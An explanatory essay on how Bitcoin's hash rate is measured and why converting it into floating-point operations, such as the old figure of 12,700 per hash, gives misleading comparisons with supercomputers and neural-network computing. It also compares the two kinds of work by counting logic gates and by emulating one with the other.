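# Hash rates, neural-network operations per second, and what comparisons between kinds of computing can show

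## What do a hash rate and a rate of floating-point operations each count?

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared public record of payments without a bank or other central operator. Machines compete to add the next batch of payments to that record, and the winner collects newly issued bitcoins. This competition, called mining, takes an enormous amount of computation, and miners measure their share of it in hashes per second. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also take an enormous amount, and their builders count it in floating-point operations. Comparing the two industries, or adding them up into one figure for the world's computing power, requires converting one unit into the other, and whether that conversion makes sense depends on what each unit counts.

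### Mining and the hash

A miner gathers pending payments into a block and puts an 80-byte header at the front. According to the *Block Chain* reference on Bitcoin's developer site, the header holds a version number, a fingerprint of the previous block's header, a fingerprint of all the payments in the new block, the time, an encoded form of a number called the target, and a four-byte number called the nonce. The nonce is there to give the miner something to change and carries no information itself.

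The miner puts the header through SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits, and then does the same to the result. The final output, called a digest, represents a whole number from 0 to 2^256 − 1, and other participants accept the block only if that number is no larger than the target. Changing the nonce by one produces a digest with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows how to pick a header with a small digest in advance. So the miner tries a nonce, compares the digest with the target, and tries another nonce if the digest is too large.

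One such trial, the double SHA-256 of one candidate header, is a hash. The hash rate is the number of hashes that a machine, or the whole network, computes per second. Bitcoin Wiki's *Hash per second* defines it the same way. Almost every hash fails. A successful one serves as proof of work because a digest small enough to succeed is very strong evidence of a great many trials. Checking the winning header takes only one hash.

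In *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper*, Ken Shirriff worked through part of a SHA-256 hash by hand. The hash is computed in rounds, and each round consists of a few logical operations on bits and additions of 32-bit whole numbers. One round took him 16 minutes and 45 seconds, and at that pace a full hash would take about a day and a half. The steps and their order are the same whatever payments the block contains, so the work suits specialized hardware.

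An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, is a chip designed for a single job. A mining ASIC's circuits compute only the mining hash, with many rounds running in parallel. The early chip that Shirriff shows managed two to three billion hashes per second, enough to try all 4.3 billion possible nonces in about two seconds. A miner who has tried them all changes the time or one of the transactions in the block, which produces a new header, and then goes through the nonces again.

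### Working out the network's hash rate

Anyone can estimate the whole network's hash rate from the public record, which shows how small each winning digest had to be and roughly when each block arrived. No one counts the hashes directly, because miners do not have to register their machines and the public record does not include failed trials.

The first of them comes in the form of a number called the difficulty, which is the easiest permitted target divided by the current one. Bitcoin Wiki's *Difficulty* goes through the derivation. At difficulty 1 the target is about 2^224, so a random 256-bit digest falls below it roughly once in 2^32 trials. At difficulty D the target is D times smaller, and a miner needs D × 2^32 hashes on average to find a block. (The exact multiplier is 2^48 / 65,535, which exceeds 2^32 by less than two thousandths of one per cent.)

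The second fact enters through a rule in the Bitcoin software. Every 2,016 blocks, the software resets the difficulty so that blocks would arrive every 600 seconds on average if miners kept hashing at the rate of the period just ended. Dividing the expected work per block by the intended time gives

network hash rate ≈ difficulty × 2^32 / 600 seconds.

The latest reset came on 27 November 2026, when the difficulty rose from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). The calculation runs as follows:

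- 145.09 × 10^12 × 4,294,967,296 ≈ 6.23 × 10^23 hashes for an average block
- 6.23 × 10^23 / 600 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 hashes per second

That is 1.04 zettahashes per second (ZH/s), or about 1,040 exahashes per second (EH/s), where an exahash is 10^18 hashes. At this difficulty, a winning digest written in binary starts with at least 79 zeros.

Strictly, the figure describes the two weeks before the reset. BTC Mining Markets put the average gap between blocks in that period at 9 minutes and 18 seconds. At the old difficulty, that gives 134.82 trillion × 2^32 / 558 seconds, which is also 1.04 ZH/s. This does not independently confirm the figure, because the software computed the new difficulty from those same block times. The figures that industry trackers publish do not come from a separate meter either. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026) that the mining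 firm Luxor had a seven-day average of 1,033 EH/s for 23 November. The same article cites the analytics company Glassnode for a fall of about 8 per cent in the network's hash rate over the year, the first annual decline since China banned mining in 2021.

Chance limits the precision of hash-rate estimates. Miners find blocks at random times, so a few blocks found quickly by chance look exactly like the output of a larger network. Jameson Lopp, in *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, estimated the rate at a single moment in 2023 from different numbers of preceding blocks. The last 1,000 blocks gave 342 EH/s, while the last block alone gave 4,470 EH/s because it happened to follow very soon after the one before. Averaging over more blocks reduces the noise, but a long enough window includes a time when the network was smaller, as with the last 10,000 blocks, which gave 322 EH/s.

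Because blocks arrive at random, an estimate from n blocks is typically off by about 1/√n of its value. That is around 9 per cent for the 120 blocks that the *getnetworkhashps* command uses by default in Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin software, and around 2 per cent for a full period of 2,016 blocks. Lopp also added up the hash rates reported by mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their rewards. The total, 362 EH/s, was close to the estimate from 1,000 blocks. Pools can count their members' work more directly, but outsiders have to take their figures on trust. A statement that the network runs at about 1 ZH/s is therefore reliable, but a reported change of 5 per cent since yesterday is usually too small to distinguish from chance.

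### Floating-point operations

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. It consists of a sign, some significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. For example, 6.5 is 1.101 × 2^2 when the significant digits are written in binary. This format lets a program store very large and very small numbers in the same number of bits, with some rounding.

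A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. Totals are also given in FLOP, so a job may take 10^20 FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of floating-point operations per second. Many publications use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for both the total and the rate, as Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Scale Your Model*, a guide to running large AI models. Counting methods also differ. Chips often carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, and some software counts that pair as one operation. Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, counts it as two FLOP, as chip makers normally do in their specifications. Overlooking this difference leads to an error of a factor of two.

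Neural networks use these operations mainly to multiply matrices, or tables of numbers. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products and passes the sum on, usually after a small further step. Because all the units in a typical layer work on the same inputs, their parameters form a matrix. If the network processes many inputs at once, those inputs form a matrix too, and the layer mainly multiplies the two. Other operations, such as rescaling values between layers, need far fewer FLOP. Designers have also favoured matrix multiplication because, with large matrices, a chip can do a lot of arithmetic for each number it loads. Doubling the sides of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four.

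To see the cost, take a matrix with 2 rows and 3 columns and multiply it by one with 3 rows and 2 columns. The result has four entries. If the first matrix has the row (1, 2, 3) and the second the column (7, 9, 11), the matching entry is 1×7 + 2×9 + 3×11 = 58, which takes three multiplications and two additions. Four entries take 20 operations. In general, an m×k matrix times a k×n matrix gives m×n entries, each with k multiplications and k − 1 additions. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* treats every multiplication as half of a multiply-add pair, which rounds the count up slightly to

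FLOP for a matrix product ≈ 2 × m × k × n.

The formula gives 24 instead of 20 for the toy example, but its relative error is negligible at the sizes that matter in AI. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP, and the formula is off by less than one part in ten thousand.

Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers first built them to draw images, but they also suit neural networks because the entries of a matrix product do not depend on one another. NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020, contains 108 processors running at 1.41 billion cycles per second, and each can complete 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying these figures, with each multiply-add counted as two operations, gives the 312 trillion FLOP/s listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Performance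 Background User's Guide*. At that speed, the product of the two large matrices would take about 3.5 thousandths of a second. The rating is the maximum for 16-bit numbers, and real programs run slower.

### The arithmetic of training

Training sets a network's parameters. For a language model, this means processing a vast amount of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusting the parameters so that the model better predicts the next token. The formula for matrix products leads to a simple estimate of how many floating-point operations this takes.

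In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. A backward pass then works out how the parameters should change. As *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, shows, this requires two further matrix products for each one in the forward pass. One tells the training program how the layer's parameters affected the error. The other traces the error to the layer's inputs, which the program needs in order to continue to the layer before. The backward pass thus adds 4 FLOP per parameter, and

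training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made this estimate common, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) were still teaching it at the University of Washington in March 2026. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, it gives 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A single A100 at its full rated speed would need about four and a half days to do this training.

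The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models contain groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. The rule also leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with others in the same text. The arithmetic for attention grows with the length of the text. In the chapter's example of a model about 8,000 units wide, it equals all the other matrix arithmetic at around 64,000 tokens. Leaving it out makes little difference for wide models and shorter texts.

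### A whole task and a single step

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its training took roughly 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. At its November 2026 rate, the Bitcoin network computes that many hashes in five minutes.

It does not follow that the network could train GPT-3 in five minutes, or in any other length of time. A hash is a whole task: the miner computes a digest from an 80-byte header and checks it against a target. A miner's hash rate and the difficulty therefore determine how often it can expect to find a block. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step that can be part of any task using floating-point numbers, such as a weather forecast, a video game or a language model. A rate in FLOP/s doesn't identify the task, and the number of steps in a job has to be worked out separately, as it is here with the rule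 of six. Comparing the two totals would require deciding how many FLOP to count for each hash, but SHA-256 uses whole-number arithmetic and contains no floating-point operations.

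## Where did the figure of 12,700 floating-point operations per hash come from?

Writers who convert Bitcoin's hash rate to floating-point operations have usually counted 12,700 per hash. The figure comes from Bitcoin Watch, a website that tracked the network. In 2011 the site displayed the network's speed in both hashes per second and floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and dividing the second number by the first gave about 12,700. At that rate, a hobbyist's graphics cards computing 1.6 billion hashes per second would have matched a machine running at 20 trillion FLOP/s, which would have ranked among the world's fastest supercomputers ten years earlier.

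The site's derivation cannot be found. One plausible reconstruction starts with the number of instructions a GPU executes per hash. In *AMD Radeon 3x faster on bitcoin mining SHA-256 hashing performance*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a programmer counted between 2,550 and 3,202 instructions for a basic SHA-256 program, depending on the chip generation. A mining hash takes two passes, so it needs roughly 5,100 to 6,400 instructions. In the time a GPU needs to start one instruction, it could in principle start a multiply-add, which counts as two FLOP. Doubling the instruction count gives 10,200 to 12,800 FLOP per hash, and a figure of 12,700 would correspond to 6,350 instructions.

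The fit is good, but it doesn't prove that anyone at Bitcoin Watch did this calculation. The closest count, 3,202, is for chips that Nvidia launched in 2012, when the factor was already in use. For the older chips in the thread, the same steps give 11,200 to 12,100. The site's operators may just as well have divided one graphics card's advertised speed by its mining rate.

### What the miners' graphics cards could have done instead

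The Genesis Block, a Bitcoin news site, explained in May 2013 what the factor was supposed to measure. The author went by "Phillip Archer", according to insideHPC's *Bitcoin Network Aggregates More Cycles than the TOP500* (2013). Lev-Ari reposted the text in *Bitcoin Network Speed 8 Times Faster than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* (2013).

Archer conceded that mining involves almost no floating-point operations and called the conversion "somewhat clumsy". The defence was that miners had a choice. A graphics card that computed hashes could have worked for a distributed computing project, which spreads a large scientific calculation over many people's machines, and such projects do need floating-point arithmetic. The 12,700 FLOP were an estimate of what the card gave up for each hash. Economists call a forgone alternative an opportunity cost, and for a single chip this opportunity-cost conversion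 is

FLOP forgone per hash = rated FLOP/s of the chip ÷ hashes per second on the same chip.

It was reasonable to estimate this in 2011. Early that year, *The Bitcoin Cryptocurrency*, by a miner who blogs as mrb, described how the most committed users ran farms of graphics cards, often the AMD Radeon HD 5970. These were ordinary gaming cards that could run other programs. If their owners had all switched from mining to a project that simulates proteins, the cards would have performed real floating-point operations, though at less than their rated speed.

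Old mining records can be used to check whether 12,700 was the right number. Bitcoin Wiki's *Non-specialized hardware comparison* lists mining rates that users reported for hundreds of cards, in many cases with the clock speed and the number of arithmetic units. Each unit can start one multiply-add, which counts as two operations, per clock cycle, so the rated speed is 2 × units × clock. The HD 5870, for example, has 1,600 units running at 850 million cycles per second, which makes 2.72 trillion FLOP/s. Users reported between 314 and 379 million hashes per second at that clock speed, so in the time the card took to compute one hash, it could have done between 7,200 and 8,700 floating-point operations at its rated speed. The table gives the same calculation for six cards from 2009 to 2012, all at their standard settings.

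| Card | Rated speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Reported mining rate (million hashes/s) | Forgone FLOP per hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon HD 5970 | 4.64 | 530–604 | 7,700–8,800 |
| AMD Radeon HD 5870 | 2.72 | 314–379 | 7,200–8,700 |
| AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 3.79 | 555 | 6,800 |
| Nvidia GTX 480 | 1.34 | 101 | 13,300 |
| Nvidia GTX 580 | 1.58 | 157 | 10,100 |
| Nvidia GTX 680 | 3.41 | 110 | 31,000 |

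The figure of 12,700 is within the table's range, close to the value for the GTX 480, so it was at least the right order of magnitude. But the highest value in the table is about four and a half times the lowest, and the cards that miners preferred are at the low end. When mrb wrote, the network ran at about 810 billion hashes per second. If it had consisted entirely of HD 5970s, it would have contained around 1,300 to 1,500 of them, with a combined rating of 6 to 7 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). The factor of 12,700 gives 10 petaFLOP/s, which is about 50% more.

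The spread comes from differences in the cards' hardware. SHA-256 constantly rotates 32-bit words, which means shifting the bits along and moving those that fall off one end to the other. The AMD cards could do this in one instruction. According to the Nvidia forum thread, the generations that include all three Nvidia cards in the table needed two, and a single-instruction version in later chips cut the total instruction count by about 20 per cent. The GTX 680 also performed shifts much more slowly than multiply-adds. It had more than twice the rated FLOP/s of the GTX 580 but mined 30 per cent more slowly.

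The figure also depends on the mining software. The two ends of the range for the HD 5870 come from different mining programs running on the same model at the same clock speed. The faster program lowered the forgone FLOP per hash by 17 per cent, although the chip's floating-point capacity was unchanged.

Critics of the conversion had expected something like this. In online discussions in 2011, they argued that there is no well-defined rate between hashes and FLOP, because SHA-256 doesn't use the floating-point arithmetic that FLOP/s measures. Most processors have separate circuits for floating-point arithmetic and for the operations SHA-256 uses. These circuits share the parts that fetch and issue instructions, but those parts usually don't limit the speed, so a chip designer can double the floating-point circuits without changing the others. The ratio between the two speeds therefore depends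 on the chip.

One reply was that some common measure ought to exist, because all computers move data and add, and people did decimal arithmetic on computers long before anyone built floating-point circuits. A processor can imitate floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, and vice versa, but imitation is very slow. The number of steps also depends on the method, so it would produce another conversion factor rather than a universal one. The critics suggested finding out which chips a supercomputer contains and looking up each chip's measured hash rate, which needs no conversion.

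The Genesis Block's article made the mistake that this advice would have prevented. Archer suggested using the factor in reverse to estimate how fast supercomputers could mine, at one hash for every 12,700 FLOP. On that basis, Sequoia, which the article called the fastest computer, would have supplied about 1.6 per cent of the network's hash rate, the ten fastest machines 5 per cent and the top 500 about 12 per cent. Supercomputers have circuits for whole-number arithmetic, so they could mine at some rate. But the factor was an estimate for miners' graphics cards, and it could be off by more than a factor of two even for those, so it can't be applied to the different processors in a supercomputer.

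### Mining ASICs and a cost of zero

The bigger problem was that miners were abandoning graphics cards. By May 2013 ASICs dominated the network, according to the text that Lev-Ari reposted, and Archer acknowledged that the estimate "breaks down" for them. A mining ASIC cannot do floating-point arithmetic at all. While it computes hashes it isn't failing to do anything else, so the forgone FLOP per hash is zero. (Its owner could have spent the money and the electricity on other computers, but that is a different opportunity cost, and the factor of 12,700 has no bearing on it.)

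In a network with both graphics cards and ASICs, the average FLOP forgone per hash depends on the share of hashes each computes. If graphics cards compute a tenth of the hashes and forgo 8,000 FLOP for each, the average over all hashes is 800. As the ASICs' share grows, the average falls towards zero. The total also falls once miners switch off their graphics cards, as most did. According to Bitcoin Wiki, by 2014 some single ASIC machines exceeded 1,000 billion hashes per second, while most graphics cards stayed below one billion and used far more power.

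The published figure rose instead, because it was still a fixed multiple of the hash rate. One new machine computing 1,000 billion hashes per second added 12.7 petaFLOP/s to it, more than three-quarters of the capacity of Sequoia, a leading supercomputer with about 16 petaFLOP/s. Yet the machine could not do even a simple floating-point addition, such as 1.5 plus 2.5.

This was already happening when the claim became famous. The Genesis Block ran its article because the published figure had passed 1 exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s), which was said to be more than eight times the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. *Bitcoin network out-muscles top 500 supercomputers* (Siluk, 2013) gave the exact figure as 1,039.79 petaFLOP/s. Dividing that by 12,700 gives 82 trillion hashes per second, the only quantity anyone had estimated from the network itself.

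Siluk passed on the warning that ASICs "don't handle flops at all", but other outlets were less careful. Quartz's *The bitcoin network is now more powerful than the top 500 supercomputers* called the network the world's first exascale computer, capable of a quintillion floating-point calculations per second, and added that much of it could do nothing except mine bitcoin. These statements contradict each other, because a machine that can only compute hashes performs no floating-point calculations.

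Gizmodo's *The World’s Most Powerful Computer Network Is Being Wasted on Bitcoin* is almost certainly wrong to say that the total left out ASICs entirely and was therefore, if anything, a little low. Trackers infer the hash rate from the blocks themselves, and a block looks the same whether an ASIC or a graphics card found it. The Genesis Block's own account also includes ASICs in the estimate, which is why their arrival was a problem. Excluding them would have resolved the contradiction and made the comparison valid, since the remaining hashes would all have come from hardware with other uses.

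The supercomputer side of the ratio was also uncertain. A factor of eight implies that the 500 machines together had about 130 petaFLOP/s. Siluk mentions a reader of the original article who put the ratio at six, which implies about 173 petaFLOP/s. The Kurzweil Library's *Bitcoin network speed 8 times faster than top 500 supercomputers combined* (2013) objected that the calculation relied on supercomputer data from 2011. It also did not make clear whether the total used theoretical peak speeds or speeds measured on Linpack, the test that determines the ranking. In 2015 the site added a note that the calculation had been questioned.

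The age of the data matters because the list changes so quickly. In June 2013, a month after the claim, TOP500 (2013) announced that the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 ranked first with 33.86 petaFLOP/s on Linpack. That was about a quarter of the speed the comparison gave for all 500 computers combined. Linpack also uses 64-bit numbers, whereas the ratings in the table above are for 32-bit numbers, which graphics cards process several times faster. A careful comparison would have had to correct for this difference even if every miner had still been using a graphics card.

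### From eight times to 600,000 times

Six months later the claimed figure had grown to 64 exaFLOP/s, or 256 times the Top 500. At 12,700 FLOP per hash, that corresponds to about 5,000 trillion hashes per second, roughly sixty times the rate in May. Miners would have needed more than eight million HD 5970s to reach that rate. The growth came from ASICs, which don't perform floating-point operations, so almost all of the additional exaFLOP/s did not correspond to real floating-point capacity.

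In January 2016 the network reached 1 EH/s. Bitcoinist (2016), again citing Bitcoin Watch, converted this to about 10.8 zettaFLOP/s (10.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s) and estimated that the network was around 300,000 times as fast as Tianhe-2 and over 43,000 times as fast as the whole Top 500 combined. It also claimed that the network could in theory run a neural network about a hundred times as powerful as a human brain, and that miners could repurpose their investment "with little effort".

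Some of these numbers are inconsistent. At the 2011 factor, one exahash per second comes to 12.7 zettaFLOP/s, not 10.8. The lower figure corresponds to 0.85 EH/s, so the website may have been averaging over a period that began before the record. The ratio of 43,000 implies a total of about 250 petaFLOP/s for the Top 500. The November 2013 claim that 64 exaFLOP/s was 256 times the list implies the same total. TOP500 publishes a new list twice a year, and its total is unlikely to have stayed the same for more than two years. Someone seems to have compared the network of 2016 with the supercomputers of 2013.

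The remark about brains assumes that one human brain is equivalent to about 10^20 FLOP/s, and Bitcoinist gave no source for that. A better estimate would not have helped, because by 2016 the network consisted of chips built for one hash function, which could not run a neural network of any size, even in theory. In 2011, when the network consisted of graphics cards, the same remark would have exaggerated a real capacity to run neural networks.

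The figure displayed on the website Bitcoin Charts kept rising. In *Fah largest supercomputer again*, a thread on the forum of the protein-simulation project Folding@home, a participant compared the project's 100 petaFLOP/s with the website's figure of 80 zettaFLOP/s, which corresponds to 6.3 EH/s at the old factor of 12,700 operations per hash. If the Bitcoin figure was right, the participant concluded, Folding@home and all government supercomputers together were "nothing compared to it". Folding@home was the kind of project that, under the opportunity-cost argument, could have used the miners' cards. The comparison made its contribution look negligible beside that of machines that could not simulate proteins.

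The most recent version dates from June 2026. Peker's *Bitcoin hash rate now 600000 times greater than top supercomputers* reported on a talk by Ala Shaabana at the Proof of Talk summit in Paris. Shaabana co-founded Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own digital tokens for work on AI models. He put Bitcoin's hash rate at over 600,000 times the combined computing power of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers, and used Bitcoin as an example of how open networks with the right incentives can gather computing resources for AI. MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Says Bitcoin Hashrate Far Outpaces Top Supercomputers* (2026) repeated the ratio but cautioned that the two kinds of system are not directly equivalent. Neither report explains how Shaabana converted hashes into a measure he could compare with supercomputer performance.

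*Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash* (Cook, 2026) put the network at around 1 ZH/s in February. At 12,700 floating-point operations per hash, that is 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Dividing by the claimed ratio of 600,000 gives about 21 exaFLOP/s, which is a believable total for the top hundred supercomputers, since the largest now exceed 1 exaFLOP/s each. At one operation per hash, the total for the hundred machines would be 1.7 petaFLOP/s, a twentieth of what Tianhe-2 alone achieved in 2013. The claimed ratio therefore makes sense only with thousands of operations per hash, and the 2011 figure is the obvious candidate.

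This is an inference, and it doesn't establish the exact value. If the hundred machines totaled 10 exaFLOP/s, the ratio would imply 6,000 FLOP per hash, and if they totaled 30, it would imply 18,000. Shaabana may also have repeated a ratio that someone else had calculated earlier from a different hash rate and an older list. But using any factor of this size means treating mining ASICs as if they performed thousands of floating-point operations per hash. Under the definition The Genesis Block gave in 2013, the correct number for those chips is zero, which would make the ratio zero instead of 600,000.

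## Can hashing and neural-network arithmetic be reduced to the same basic operations?

The factor of 12,700 depended on which graphics cards miners happened to own. A sounder unit would come from the computations themselves, and a serious candidate is the logic gate, a small circuit that takes one or two bits and outputs one. All digital chips work by switching these gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when they differ. A NOT gate reverses its single input. Engineers can build any digital computation out of such gates, including a hash and a floating-point multiplication. Dividing the number of gates in a hash by the number in a floating-point multiplication should then give a number of FLOP per hash that doesn't depend on which graphics cards miners use.

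The counting is straightforward, if tedious, but it doesn't settle on one number.

### The operations in one hash

It is easier to start one level above gates, with operations on whole 32-bit words. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government document that defines SHA-256, describes the function in these terms. Its core is a procedure called compression, which mixes 512 bits of input into a state of eight words, labelled *a* to *h*. A compression first stretches the 16 input words into 64, known as the message schedule. It then runs 64 rounds, each of which uses one word of the schedule. A round computes two temporary words:

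T1 = h + Σ1(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W

T2 = Σ0(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

Here W is the next word of the schedule and K is a constant. Each Σ function XORs three rotated copies of a word. In Ch, short for "choose", each bit of *e* selects the matching bit of either *f* or *g*. Maj takes the majority value of three bits. The eight words then move along one place, except that the new *e* is d + T1 and the new *a* is T1 + T2.

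As the standard writes the formulas, one round contains:

- 7 additions (four in T1, one in T2, one each for the new *e* and *a*)
- 10 operations in the two Σ functions, each with three rotations and two XORs
- 4 operations in Ch and 5 in Maj

Each of the 64 rounds takes 26 word operations, seven of them additions. Each of the 48 new schedule words takes 13, three of them additions, and eight final additions combine the result with the starting state. One compression therefore takes 26 × 64 + 13 × 48 + 8 = 2,296 word operations, of which 7 × 64 + 3 × 48 + 8 = 600 are additions.

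A programmer can get the same result with fewer operations. The standard's formula for Ch has four operations, but g XOR (e AND (f XOR g)) gives the same output with three. A similar rewriting of Maj saves one more operation per round and brings the total down to 2,168.

An 80-byte block header is too long for a single compression, so the first SHA-256 takes two compressions and the second takes one more. The nonce is in the last 16 bytes of the header, which only the second compression processes, so the miner can run the first compression once and reuse the result for all 4.3 billion nonces. Each trial then takes two compressions, or 4,336 word operations.

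### How the count changes with the chip and the method

*A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (Tannu, Das and colleagues, 2019) describes a mining circuit in which rotations and shifts need no logic. Every rotation in SHA-256 moves the bits by a fixed distance, so the designer connects each wire to its new position. Leaving out rotations and shifts reduces the count to 2,992 operations per hash. On a processor without a rotate instruction, each rotation takes two shifts and an OR, following the standard's definition, which raises the count to 6,640. A programmer reported about 5,100 to 6,400 instructions per mining hash on Nvidia's GPUs, which is between these two counts.

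Miners also skip work whose outcome they already know or don't need. Courtois, Grajek and Naik (2013), in *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining*, started from three compressions per hash and showed that miners need at most 1.89. Reusing the first compression accounts for most of the saving. The rest comes from seven rounds:

- The nonce enters the next compression in its fourth round, so the first three rounds are the same for every nonce.
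- In the fourth round, raising the nonce by one just raises two words of the state by one, so the chip can update them directly.
- In the last compression, the part of the digest that has to be zero is ready after 61 of the 64 rounds. It is almost never zero, and the chip can then drop the candidate and skip the last three rounds.

Seven rounds are 7/64 of a compression, so skipping them leaves 2 − 7/64 ≈ 1.89 compressions. The saving at the end depends on which end of the digest Bitcoin's designers chose for the required zeros. If they had chosen the other end, miners would have needed 63 of the 64 rounds.

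A later trick saves further work by reusing the message schedule of the first compression in the loop. This schedule depends only on the last 16 bytes of the header, so a miner can prepare several headers that differ earlier on but share those bytes, and compute the schedule once for all of them. *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016) estimates the gain by assuming that the schedule makes up a quarter of the work. Sharing it between two headers then saves 12.5 per cent, sharing it between five saves 20 per cent, and the saving can never exceed 25 per cent.

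Counting word operations gives a smaller gain. The schedule takes 13 × 48 = 624 of the 4,336 operations, or 14 per cent, so sharing it among five headers saves less than 12 per cent. The difference between the two gains probably comes from storage, which is not included in the count. A chip that works on many nonces at once has to carry 16 words of schedule from stage to stage, compared with eight words of state.

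These shortcuts have reduced the work behind each hash, but the hash rate counts every hash the same.

### From words to gates

Word operations also differ in how much circuitry they need. XOR handles each of the 32 bits separately, while addition has to pass carries from one bit to the next. Counting logic gates gives a finer measure, and engineers who design arithmetic units for neural networks publish gate estimates that also work for hashing.

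*Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) counts an AND or OR as one gate and a full adder, the circuit that adds two bits and a carry, as seven. These counts imply two gates for an XOR and about 220 for a 32-bit addition. A compression then takes about 179,000 gates, nearly three-quarters of them for additions, and a hash takes about 358,000.

According to the same paper, the multiply-add used in neural networks takes 2,208 gates with 8-bit inputs and a 32-bit running total. Its formula for the multiplier implies that 16-bit inputs would add around 900 gates, bringing the total to roughly 3,100. At two FLOP per multiply-add, that is about 1,550 gates per FLOP, so one hash takes as many gates as 230 FLOP.

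Old energy measurements lead to a similar estimate. *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (Luo and Sun, 2024) reproduces a well-known 2014 table of the energy used by single operations, in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A 32-bit integer addition takes 0.1 pJ, a 16-bit floating-point multiplication 1.1 pJ and a 32-bit floating-point addition 0.9 pJ. The 1,200 additions in a hash would use 120 pJ, enough for 60 multiply-adds, or 120 FLOP. Including the hash's logic operations would raise that figure. If only arithmetic circuits mattered, a hash would be equivalent to one or two hundred 16-bit FLOP.

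Even so, 230 is a rough figure. The count assumes the simplest adders, in which a carry may have to travel through all 32 positions. Faster adders take more gates. Mining chips postpone most of the carries, which leaves two full additions in a round instead of seven, as Courtois and colleagues show. Precision matters too, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits in its inputs. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) reports that an integer multiplication circuit grew 5.2-fold when its inputs went from 4 bits to 8.

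Published estimates also disagree. Luo and Sun put a 16-bit multiplication at 584 gates, although they give adders a higher weight. Their figure is almost certainly too low, because their formula makes the number of adders grow in proportion to the number of digits, while they describe the work of multiplication as growing with the square of that number. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), whose method many such estimates follow, warns that a raw gate count is only an indication of a chip's area and power.

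### Imitating one kind of arithmetic with the other

Hashing and neural-network arithmetic both reduce to logic gates, so the operations of either can be used to emulate the other. If gates were a reliable common unit for comparing them, the overhead of emulation would be about the same in both directions.

Cryptographers have built floating-point arithmetic entirely from bit operations. *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits* is a collection of circuits for protocols that let several parties compute on secret data. Its floating-point circuits come from a software library that performs floating-point arithmetic using integer instructions. Adding two 64-bit floating-point numbers takes 15,637 gates, and multiplying them takes 44,899. The collection's circuit for one SHA-256 compression has 135,073 gates, so the two compressions in a mining hash have as many gates as about four and a half multiply-adds,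 or about 9 FLOP.

The figure of 9 FLOP per hash depends on what the circuits were designed for. In these protocols, AND gates require a lot of work and XOR gates almost none, so the designers kept the number of ANDs low. If only ANDs are counted, a hash is equivalent to 3.6 FLOP. An earlier SHA-256 circuit in *(Bristol Format) Circuits of Basic Functions Suitable For MPC and FHE* computed the same function with four times as many ANDs.

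A program can also compute a hash with floating-point arithmetic by storing each bit as the number 0 or 1. Then a AND b is a × b, NOT a is 1 − a, and a XOR b is (a − b)². AND and NOT each take one FLOP, and XOR takes two. Computing every gate in the newer SHA-256 circuit this way takes about 246,000 FLOP per compression and 490,000 per hash.

So the operations in one hash can perform 9 FLOP, but computing one hash with floating-point arithmetic takes 490,000 FLOP. More efficient programs would narrow the gap. A 64-bit floating-point number can hold a whole 32-bit word exactly, so adding two words takes only a few FLOP. But rotations and XORs act on individual bits, so the program would have to keep converting between numbers and bits.

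Unlike hashing, neural networks often work well with approximate arithmetic, so simpler operations can replace some of the exact ones. Luo and Sun replace floating-point multiplication with integer addition. Multiplying 1 + x by 1 + y gives 1 + x + y + xy, and their method replaces xy, the only part that needs a multiplier, with a small constant. For 1.25 × 1.5, a constant of 1/16 gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.0625 = 1.8125, about 3 per cent below the exact result of 1.875. In language models that used the method for attention, average scores on reasoning tasks fell by only 0.07 per cent. For very short number formats, *On Approximate 8-bit Floating-Point Operations Using Integer Operations* (2024) finds that simple integer operations give correctly rounded results in most cases.

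A miner can't accept even a one-bit error, because one wrong bit produces an unrelated digest. Neural networks can tolerate some error, so the number of gates in a useful FLOP can shrink as AI researchers learn how much.

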